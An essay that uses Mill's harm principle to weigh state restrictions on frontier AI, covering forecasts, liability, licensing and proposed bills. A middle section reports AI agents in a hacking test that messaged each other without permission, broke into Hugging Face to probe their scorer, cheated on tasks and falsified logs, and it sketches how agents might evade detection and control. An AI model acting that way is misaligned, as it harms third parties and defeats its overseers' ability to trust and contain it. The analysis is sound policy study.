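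Later results have not shown which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the institute's plan to use questions about 2030 to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years differ from other forecasters in their views about long-term dangers.

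Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess high. They don't discuss why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people. That is a reasonable rule for deciding when the state may act, but a poor way to find the most accurate estimate, which requires correcting errors in both directions.

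The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years, but did not ask about extinction. The experts answered separately for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

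| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The survey also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 per cent and the median superforecaster at 70 per cent. The gap was much wider for extinction in 2022, when the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The comparison is rough because the panels and questions were different, but it suggests that forecasters have more evidence to draw on when the disaster is of a familiar size.

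To decide about the developer's training run, the government needs to know how much danger one order would remove. None of these figures measures that, because they cover everything AI might do over years or decades. The forecasts also partly depend on what people will do about the danger. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used an asteroid as an example. If astronomers saw one heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it, and a forecaster who expected them to succeed would put the risk close to zero, even though people would still need to deflect it.

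### Beliefs that reasonable people can reject

Even a poor estimate might be enough if the state were free to act on its best guess, so Narayanan and Kapoor also need a premise about state power. They call it a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit freedom "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If a government forbids developers to release their models openly, the people who would have used those models can ask why they must make this sacrifice, and quoting somebody's guess does not answer them.

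Narayanan and Kapoor's test differs from Mill's, though it sounds similar and also protects people from overconfident rulers. Mill asks what a restriction is for, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether people could reasonably reject the belief behind it. If every reasonable person agreed that a drug ruins its users' health, a ban for the users' own good would pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test but fail Mill's. Suppose instead that there is good evidence that dust from a factory causes lung disease in the neighbourhood, but some competent doctors still doubt it. On the evidential reading of "definite risk", Mill would let the state act. Narayanan and Kapoor's premise, taken literally, would require the state to wait until those doctors were convinced.

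Mill also argued, in the second chapter of *On Liberty*, that people may act on an opinion that could be wrong if everyone has been free to attack it and nobody has refuted it. Because this condition does not require agreement, a government with real grounds to fear a catastrophe could act after open debate, even if some critics remained unconvinced.

Tokson's objection that the premise would invalidate much existing law is a good one if the premise is taken literally, but Narayanan and Kapoor apply it less strictly. They think justification matters most when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly, and they accept that less burdensome measures need not satisfy every reasonable person. On this reading, a guess could not support a ban on AI development but might support a duty to report accidents.

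The case against restricting AI is also uncertain. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but reasonable people can reject that belief too. Their argument that people can keep AI under control without drastic policies is just as controversial. They can reply that only the use of force needs a special justification, so a state that leaves developers alone doesn't have to prove anything. Mill could accept only part of that reply, because the public has not consented to the danger and its interests count as well as the developer's freedom.

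### What rough estimates can do

Tokson thinks that history is a better guide than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. No machine has ever wiped out a species, but he divides the danger into parts that have precedents. AI already surpasses people in narrow fields such as chess. AI systems have also pursued the wrong goal. For example, one that was supposed to sort data quickly deleted it because that was quickest. And when humans came to dominate the planet, other species began to die out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. An expert can estimate the probability of each part and multiply these estimates together.

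However, multiplying the probabilities makes disagreements larger. In the table, two invented experts estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Worried expert | Sceptical expert |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AI that surpasses humans generally | 90% | 20% |
| Its goals conflict with human interests | 50% | 5% |
| Humanity dies out as a result | 40% | 1% |
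| All three | 18% | 0.01% |

The experts' overall estimates differ by a factor of 1,800, although their estimates for any one step never differ by more than a factor of 40. Tokson's precedents don't show which expert is right, since a history of lost species isn't evidence of how an AI would treat people. The precedents do give some reason to think that each step is possible, which matters for Mill's principle because it doesn't require a numerical estimate.

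Other defenders of forecasting claim only that a rough number is better than a vague word. An official who calls a risk "negligible" is also making a forecast, but listeners may take it to mean anything from one in a hundred to one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan baffled experts when, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 per cent. They use the story to show that people misunderstand numbers, but it also supports using them, because if Khan had only said that she was optimistic, nobody would have known how much danger she had in mind.

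Forecasts can also show that informed opinion is changing. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this example, because wars have many precedents and the outcome was known within weeks. If estimates of the risk of extinction rose as sharply, officials would not know whether the new figure was accurate, but the rise would justify an inquiry into what had changed the forecasters' minds, even if it did not justify a ban.

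Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that people can't estimate the chance of a disaster nobody has imagined, and that they tend to assume nothing will be worse than the worst thing they remember. They propose a remedy from terrorism insurance. A US government programme describes a fictional attack to insurers, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, and asks what it would cost them. In the AI version, one team would write detailed stories about AI disasters, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. The team would publish the results and then write the next story.

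Suppose the underwriters estimate that a collapse of the power grid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion. They give a worldwide failure of payment systems a 1 in 10,000 chance and a cost of $2 trillion. The expected loss is then $50 million plus $200 million, or $250 million a year. If the team thinks of another disaster, with a 1 in 100,000 chance and a cost of $100 trillion, the expected loss rises to $1.25 billion a year. A total that covers only the disasters people have thought of can therefore be far too low. The exercise can also calm people, because a vague fear may look much less likely once somebody has to spell out every step.

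But in the terrorism exercise, insurers mainly estimate losses, which they know about from ordinary claims. Underwriters of AI disasters would also have to estimate probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that the underwriters would be guessing like everyone else. The method looks more useful for turning ignorance into Knightian uncertainty than for turning that uncertainty into measured risk.

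### How much risk is too much

Even if the government had a reliable probability, it would still have to decide whether that probability was too high. Other industries have official limits on risk. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that AI developers mostly set capability thresholds instead, which trigger precautions when a model can do certain dangerous things.

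A capability threshold doesn't measure how likely harm is or set how much of it to accept. Under one part of OpenAI's definition, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. When OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra, it said the model was its first to reach that level. Outsiders could learn from this that the model was very capable at hacking, but not how likely somebody was to use it to shut down a hospital, or what likelihood the company considered tolerable.

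Some developers judge a new model by how much it adds to existing danger. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total can then creep up unnoticed. If each model is allowed to be 10 per cent more dangerous than the one before, the tenth successor could be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original.

### Grading the dangers

Break-ins by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, have already happened. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let outside investigators study the records, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports what they found. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

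Many of the agents were trying to cheat on tasks that mistakes in the test had made impossible to complete. Judging by their recorded reasoning, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, even though they recognised that this was not part of their task. Some also falsified their activity records. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated.

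The evidence has limits. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that often made mistakes. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans, since most of the cheating was aimed at the automatic scorer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) adds that the agents never copied themselves off OpenAI's computers.

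Still, this attack did actual damage to an identifiable victim, and there was a clear duty not to break into the victim's systems. The risk of another break-in is definite on both the determinate and the evidential readings of Mill's phrase, although nobody can yet calculate how often to expect one. Models are also becoming better at such attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack. On one set of tests using real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14 per cent for Sol to 63 per cent for Astra on easy tasks, and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones, though neither model solved any task in the top category. Success in a test doesn't always carry over to a real network. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, has pointed out that its simulated networks lacked the active defenders and defensive tools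 of well-guarded real ones.

The risk of biological misuse is less definite. According to Carpenter and colleagues, few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, and the worry is that AI could give the knowledge to people who have only the motive. In an exercise that the research organisation RAND published in 2024, teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and using a language model made little difference to their plans. This is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Biological weapons and the motive to use them existed before AI, so the dispute is over how much AI adds to the risk. Researchers could measure this by comparing people who have a model with people who don't, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often fail to study how much their models increase what people can do.

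How definite the risk of human extinction is depends heavily on how extinction would come about. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes. Most writers have the decisive route in mind, in which a superintelligent AI suddenly destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord even defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In the accumulative route, which worried Vredenburgh, many smaller harms add up.

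The evidence for these routes has different gaps. The small harms on the accumulative route, such as fraud and security breaches, are already happening, and people can count at least some of them, but nobody knows whether they are pushing society towards a collapse or how close that collapse might be. Nobody has observed the catastrophe on the decisive route or anything near it, and Ziosi and colleagues note that there are no relevant historical data on loss of control.

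This also affects how widely Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies. A state that restrains fraud or break-ins can justify itself to the people it restrains by pointing to the victims. If these harms would also have added up to a catastrophe, the state reduces that danger too, without having to quantify it. On the decisive route, the catastrophe itself has to justify the restraint, so the state can't avoid quantifying the danger.

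| Danger | What people have observed | What they still don't know | Readings of "definite" that it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins by AI agents | Agents broke into a real company | How often to expect it | Determinate and evidential |
| Biological misuse | Past attacks without AI, and an early exercise in which AI added little | How much current models add | Determinate; evidential in part |
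| Accumulative collapse | Many of the smaller harms | Whether and when they add up | Evidential for the smaller harms only |
| Extinction after loss of control | Agents that evaded limits during tests | Whether this could lead to extinction, and how likely that is | Determinate; evidential disputed |

None of the four, not even the break-ins, meets the probabilistic reading if it demands a chance that people can calculate.

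### What a break-in can show about extinction

The last case in the table is the hardest, because people disagree about whether the break-in at Hugging Face is evidence for it. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a good case that it is. Early language models only answered questions. Developers then trained them to complete tasks such as programming and hacking, and the theory of misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) predicts that such training will produce models that pursue success in ways nobody wanted. The post calls the break-in a "textbook-perfect example" of this. On this view, critics can no longer say that the dangerous tendency exists only in theory.

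People who fear loss of control can also describe how the same tendency might lead to much worse harm. More capable agents might hide inside their developer's computers, weaken the systems meant to detect them, and influence the training of later models. By the time anyone noticed, governments and armies might depend on those models. Each step resembles something the agents did on a small scale in July, when they communicated without permission, worked together and tampered with records.

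In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), published before METR's report, the legal scholar Kate Klonick argues instead that the models escaped because OpenAI had lowered their safeguards for the test and failed to contain them properly. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, likewise says that basic engineering practices could have prevented the break-in. She thinks talk of machines with intentions helps OpenAI avoid responsibility.

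*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) describes a precedent from 1988, when a graduate student released a program meant to measure the size of the early internet. Because of a bug, the program spread out of control and disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. No catastrophe followed, and the accident led to the first emergency response team for computer security. People spent the next decade and a half building a wider system around that team.

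Klonick and Khlaaf may well be right about who was to blame, but the models could still be dangerous. If a dog bites a passer-by after its owner leaves the gate open, the owner is negligent and the dog is also dangerous. The agents could be dangerous even if they were only trying to get a good score, because a model can do great damage without malice, and most theories about loss of control don't assume any.

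The critics have a better argument, which is that a break-in is far from extinction. In Mill's terms, the events of July prove that there is an adequate cause of break-ins, but not that the same cause is adequate to kill everyone. To do that, the agents would also have to keep control of computers while people tried to shut them down, and then overcome every human defence.

Researchers can extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones because the same physics applies to rocks of every size and rocks don't change their behaviour. Extrapolating from small AI incidents to large ones is less reliable, because stronger models may behave differently from weaker ones and people learn from small accidents. These two effects bias the estimate in opposite directions, so a count of incidents could either overstate or understate the risk of extinction.

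How much a break-in should change someone's mind depends on what she expected beforehand. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent and another puts it at one in a million. Both think a break-in like this is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. After the break-in, the worried person should raise her estimate to about 53 per cent and the sceptic should raise his to one in 100,000, which leaves them still far apart. If the sceptic thinks careless companies would cause such accidents just as often in either kind of world, he has no reason to change his estimate at all.

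The two explanations make different predictions, so later evidence could help decide between them. If poor containment was the whole problem, break-ins should become rare once developers keep their safeguards on and build better test environments. If the training itself produces agents that look for ways around obstacles, stronger models should keep finding new ways around them after the old gaps have closed. That result would give a government much firmer grounds for thinking that a particular training run could produce a model its developer can't contain, though it would not establish the probability of extinction.

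## What each principle would let the state do

A government with good grounds to fear a training run still has to choose a response, which could be anything from a warning to a ban. In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill asks how far the state may go to prevent crimes and accidents. He thought nobody disputed that governments should take precautions against crime before it happens. But he considered the power to prevent crimes "far more liable to be abused" than the power to punish them, because officials can fairly describe almost any innocent activity as making some crime easier. Anyone who buys a ladder, for example, is better equipped for burglary. The state has to show that a burglar broke into a house before it can punish him, but it could restrict the sale of ladders just because a buyer might break into one.

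### Unsafe bridges and poisons

Mill imagines an official who sees a man about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the official may seize him and turn him back. Mill sees no real infringement of liberty, since liberty means doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the official may only warn him, because only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk.

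The man on the bridge risks only his own life, so the example does not support critics of AI regulation who might use it to argue that the state may only warn people about uncertain dangers. A developer who trains a dangerous model is more like a coachman who drives sleeping passengers across the bridge. Mill's rule does apply to people who rely on a model in their own affairs. The state may tell a man that a chatbot gives poor investment advice, but it should let him follow that advice with his own money.

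Poisons are more like AI, because a buyer may use them on somebody else. Mill would ban their manufacture if people used them only for murder. Since they also have innocent and useful purposes, he looked for rules that would obstruct a murderer without much inconvenience to anyone else. He would let the law require a warning label, since every buyer would want to know that a drug is poisonous. The law could also make the seller record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact substance and quantity, and the buyer's stated purpose. A buyer without a prescription might have to bring a witness. But Mill rejected a general requirement for a medical certificate, because it would make poisons always expensive and sometimes impossible to obtain for legitimate uses.

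Mill borrowed the idea behind the poison register from Jeremy Bentham, who called it "preappointed evidence". People create a record at the time of a transaction in case somebody needs it later, as they do when they sign a contract before witnesses. A poisoner can still buy arsenic, but the register makes it much harder for him to use it undetected.

A developer could follow the same rules for a model that is good at hacking. A security firm would identify itself, state its purpose and get access, and the police could consult the records after an attack. The rules would not work if anyone could download the model and run it privately. They would also deter only people who fear the police, so they would do little about a model that escaped.

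### When punishment comes too late

Mill could leave most buyers of poison alone because the courts would punish those who used it to murder. Nobody could enforce the law after an extinction, so the threat of punishment would do little to deter anyone from causing one. Courts would be of limited use even after a disaster that most people survived, because a company can't pay more in damages than it has.

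Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and can buy a safeguard for $500 million. The safeguard reduces the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, so it is worth $10 billion to the public. But the most the developer can lose is $100 billion, so the safeguard saves it only $100 million in expected damages. A developer that cared only about profit would not buy it. If the disaster would instead cause $50 billion in damage and the safeguard cut its chance by two percentage points, the safeguard would be worth $1 billion to both the public and the developer, so the developer would buy it.

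For disasters that companies can pay for, liability has an advantage over regulation. Weil (2025) points out in *The case for AI liability* that legislators have to agree roughly how dangerous AI is before they can decide how strict the rules should be. Courts don't need that agreement, because they deal with harm that has already happened. A developer who thinks the danger is slight can go ahead, and will pay for the harm if it is wrong.

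Weil favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, the usual alternative, courts ask rather narrow questions. If an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, they ask whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the journey was worth the danger or whether he should have driven a smaller car. Weil expects courts likewise to ask whether an AI company used established safety techniques, not whether it should have built the system at all. Strict liability gives the company a reason to ask itself whether it should build the system.

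He helped design a bill in Rhode Island for cases where nobody would otherwise be liable. Suppose a man tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and it steals people's identities and covers its tracks. Under existing law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer failed to take, which may be impossible. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if the victims showed that the agent's conduct would be unlawful for a human, and that neither the man nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it.

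Mill would have little reason to object to any of this, because liability restrains nobody in advance and protects people who never agreed to bear the risk. Weil also mentions compulsory insurance, which would increase the money available to victims, though no insurer could cover $10 trillion. In earlier work he proposed extra damages for near misses, so that a company whose system did modest harm would also pay for the catastrophe it could easily have caused. That would strengthen the incentive while the company could still pay and the courts still functioned, but only if a near miss came before the catastrophe. Otherwise the state would have to use its preventive power, which Mill trusted less.

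### From disclosure to a moratorium

The table lists six preventive measures, roughly from the mildest to the most severe, with the evidence the state would need for each. The column for Mill assumes that he requires real grounds for expecting damage but no measured probability. The Rio Declaration sets no minimum standard of evidence, so the column for weak precaution uses the European Commission's test of reasonable grounds for concern.

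| Measure | Mill | Weak precaution | Strong precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Products of this kind can harm other people | Reasonable grounds for concern | None; the developer must disclose enough to make its case |
| Incident reporting | Products of this kind can harm other people | Reasonable grounds for concern | None; the developer must report |
| Outside testing | Models of this kind may have abilities that endanger others | Grounds for concern about something that tests could detect | None; the developer must pass the tests |
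| Licensing | The activity can do grave harm that milder rules would not prevent | Grounds for concern about harm grave enough to justify the cost | None; the developer must show that it deserves the licence |
| Waiting period | Real grounds to fear the next step, and a use for the time | Grounds for concern about a danger that people can study or reduce while they wait | None; the wait ends when the developer shows that the next step is safe enough |
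| Moratorium | Real grounds to expect grave harm from the banned activity, and no milder remedy | Grounds for concern about harm so grave that even a ban is worth its cost | None; the ban lasts until its opponents show that the activity is safe enough |

Under strong precaution, the state still needs some reason to call an activity threatening, but then it has nothing more to prove, however severe the measure. Under the other two principles, the state needs a stronger case for a more severe restraint.

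**Disclosure** is the modern equivalent of Mill's label on poison. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* describes the bill that became California's SB 53, a law that makes the biggest AI companies disclose their safety protocols. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Such measures are the easiest to justify and to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states enacted modest rules resembling existing industry practice, while the strictest proposals failed. The comparison with poison is limited because the effects of arsenic are known, whereas an AI developer can disclose only the dangers that somebody has found.

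**Incident reporting** helps with that problem, because regulators learn from accidents at every company. The Californian bill gave companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Mill made a general argument for such rules when discussing local government. He wanted power to be as dispersed as efficiency allowed, but information to be as centralised as possible, and he thought the central body should have "a right to know all that is done". That body would share what each town learned with the others, and otherwise do little more than make local officials obey the law.

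The European Union's AI Act also relies heavily on information. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, and it set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's power to fine them. The text leaves some doubt about which incidents count, and Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues for a broad reading that includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's computers. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) traces the Act to the precautionary principle. If that is right, the Act applies a fairly weak version of the principle to these models, since developers don't need official permission to release them.

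**Outside testing** restrains a company more, since somebody else examines its work, but the main difficulty is practical. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's blueprint for federal law depends on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. A compulsory test that can't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones burdens developers without protecting anyone, so it would fail both Mill's demand that a restraint do more good than harm and Rio's requirement that measures be cost-effective. Under strong precaution, the lack of a good test counts against the developer, who cannot show that its model is safe.

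**Licensing** reverses the burden of proof, as the approval of new medicines does. Mill accepted some licences. He would let only people of known respectability sell alcohol for drinking on the premises, and would withdraw their licence if disorder repeatedly occurred there. But he objected to limiting the number of pubs to make drink harder to get, and he thought the power to exclude people from professions for lack of qualifications was too dangerous to give any government. By the same reasoning, he could let the state license AI developers according to their conduct and safeguards, but not ration licences because officials thought the country had enough AI.

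**A waiting period** delays everyone for a fixed time, without anyone having to show that a particular model is dangerous. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, though Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days.

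If developing a model takes six months, a 14-day wait under such a rule would add about 8 per cent to the time between models. If AI shortened the work to ten days, the same wait would more than double that time. As long as each model needs the help of the last one, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait allows four. The rule would therefore slow development only slightly while progress is slow, and would slow it most in the case people fear, where each model builds the next faster than anyone can check it.

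Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but it supports the view that people can use a delay productively. A waiting period justified this way ends by itself, whereas a strong precautionary principle would extend it until the developer had proved its case.

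**A moratorium** is the hardest measure for Mill to accept. He would ban a poison only if it had no innocent use, and AI has many. But he was weighing the convenience of honest buyers against occasional murders, and milder rules would catch most murderers. Neither point would hold if stronger models might kill everybody and no register or test could prevent it. The state could then ban the dangerous experiments, but only if it had real grounds for thinking that they were dangerous and that milder measures would not be enough.

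### Who has to make the case

Recent American proposals place the burden of proof very differently. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's conditions for blocking a model's release or use. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and it must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. It must also involve more than $1 billion of damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

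The Commerce Department would have to prove all this to a federal court. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) adds that the court would owe no deference to the department or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

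The bill resembles Mill's principle in requiring the state to show grounds before it uses force, but it sets a stricter test. Mill requires a probability of damage to others, but nowhere requires the damage to be imminent. (Urgency matters in his bridge example because the man the official seizes endangers only himself.) The state could therefore act against a model likely to cause a disaster in two years under Mill's principle, but perhaps not under the bill. The court's one-sided instructions are also hard to defend on Mill's principles, because he counted the interests of the people at risk as well as the liberty of the person restrained.

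Anthropic's earlier position was closer to Mill's. In June it proposed letting governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, defended the draft, arguing that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse. He also conceded that the standard must not be so high that officials can never use the power.

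In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that officials should block a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with AI are permanent. He notes that even in workplace safety, to which Cimino compared the bill, the government can get a temporary order before the company gets a hearing.

The main rival in Congress to Anthropic's draft bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators, but only the FRONTIER Act sets standards for them. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the developer, as long as the fee didn't depend on their findings. They would have to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent risk within 72 hours of discovering it. Charlie Bullock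 of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audits. That weakness makes the burden of proof heavier in practice, because officials would depend on those evaluators for much of their evidence.

Amodei (2026) went further the following month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside the companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that the government could also block a training run under his proposal, and that Amodei would rather stop models whose abilities have outgrown their safeguards than limit computing power. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train,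 since an agency could act even without an imminent risk.

Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on what safeguards people use and isn't a fixed probability, like a roll of dice, so he would have the state examine those safeguards. This helps under deep uncertainty, because officials can find out whether a company has tested its containment system without agreeing on the chance of extinction. They would still have to decide how strong the containment should be, and someone who thinks an escape would be fatal will ask for much stronger containment than someone who expects a nuisance.

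Two other proposals would stop much more. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI companies in November 2026 to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders.

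| Proposal | What it would stop | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | The release or use of a model | The Commerce Department must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's November plan | The release or training of a model | An agency must find that the model's abilities have outgrown its safeguards |
| Public Citizen's lawsuit | Further development of the most advanced models | The plaintiffs must show that the companies are breaking the law |
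| Statement on Superintelligence | The development of superintelligence | Its supporters must win scientific consensus and public support |

Only the Statement is a clear case of strong precaution. The lawsuit asks for a remedy almost as drastic, but the plaintiffs have to make the case for it, as Mill would wish. Citing the companies' own warnings is clever, because a developer can't easily dismiss a fear it has expressed in public. But an executive's warning is evidence of what he believes, and the court would still need to know his reasons.

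The Statement's demand for public support goes beyond safety. Mill would dislike it as a test of truth, because a majority can be wrong. It makes more sense as a substitute for the consent of everyone who would bear the risks. A majority vote is still a poor substitute, because it also binds the people who refused.

### Who controls the power to stop a model

Mill's strongest general reason for limiting government was "the great evil of adding unnecessarily to its power". Each new function makes more ambitious people dependent on officials' favour. If the state ran the railways, banks and universities, he thought, the country would be free only in name, even with a free press and an elected legislature. Power over frontier AI alone could have this effect if businesses, hospitals and armies all depended on a few models that officials could switch off.

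The United States has come close to such a power without a statute. An executive order of June 2026 invited companies to give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of a model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare article from October 2026, describes the result as licensing in practice.

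The method is poor on either principle, whatever the merits of those decisions. Companies can't try to meet a standard they don't know, and the public can't tell a safety order from a political favour. Mowshowitz accepts the need for quick orders but thinks this one damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. He would prefer a formal power that companies could promptly challenge in court. Amodei likewise asks for a defined process so that decisions are not arbitrary or secret.

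Libertarian critics doubt that a better statute would solve the problem. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, finds that, from the printing press to ChatGPT, people have repeatedly marveled at an invention, then feared it, then legislated. Legislators can't gather the detailed and changing knowledge that good rules need. The largest companies have the most to gain from influencing the rules, while each other person bears only a small part of the cost, so the law ends up protecting the companies it was meant to control. Dickinson would rely on the general law of contract, injury and crime, and let judges adapt it case by case.

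Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic, too, of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The proposal partly addresses this concern because it would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, and only to models trained with very large amounts of computing. A new company would be exempt at first, but the rules could still discourage a rival that was about to reach the thresholds.

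Dickinson's argument is persuasive for dangers that courts can deal with afterwards, such as a chatbot defaming someone, where judges can work out case by case who should pay. But this method needs a series of cases, and there may not be one after a catastrophe. His warning about capture is harder to dismiss, because a captured regulator could approve a dangerous model and give the public false confidence in it.

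But leaving the companies alone does not disperse power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) calls the present race among "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" a recipe for the worst outcomes. He also objects to letting them regulate themselves, and points out that the man proposing a slowdown runs the leading company. On the day Amodei's November essay came out, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on AI's abilities that would rise only as safeguards were shown to work. According to Parekh, the proposal includes no government role or means of enforcement, so the public would depend on the companies to keep their word.

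Mill generally wanted towns to manage their own affairs, but he defended unusually strong national powers over poor relief because no town had a right to cause poverty in neighbouring towns by managing itself badly. His reasoning supports central power even more clearly when a laboratory's mistakes could affect everyone. Mill also thought officials become lazy or reckless unless equally able people outside government criticise them. The same is true of AI companies, which employ many of the people best able to judge their work, so evaluators and independent researchers need enough access to check both the companies and the state.

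The state can also limit abuse by requiring stronger evidence the longer an order lasts. Suppose blocking a model costs $200 million a week and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the model is dangerous. On a cost-benefit test, a one-week block is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 2 per cent. A 26-week block costs $5.2 billion, so the chance must be above 52 per cent. Nobody will have exact figures, but the need for stronger evidence as a block continues supports a compromise between Cimino and Mowshowitz. An official could stop a model for a few days on reasonable suspicion but would have to give a court stronger evidence for each extension.

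### Acting before anyone settles the probabilities

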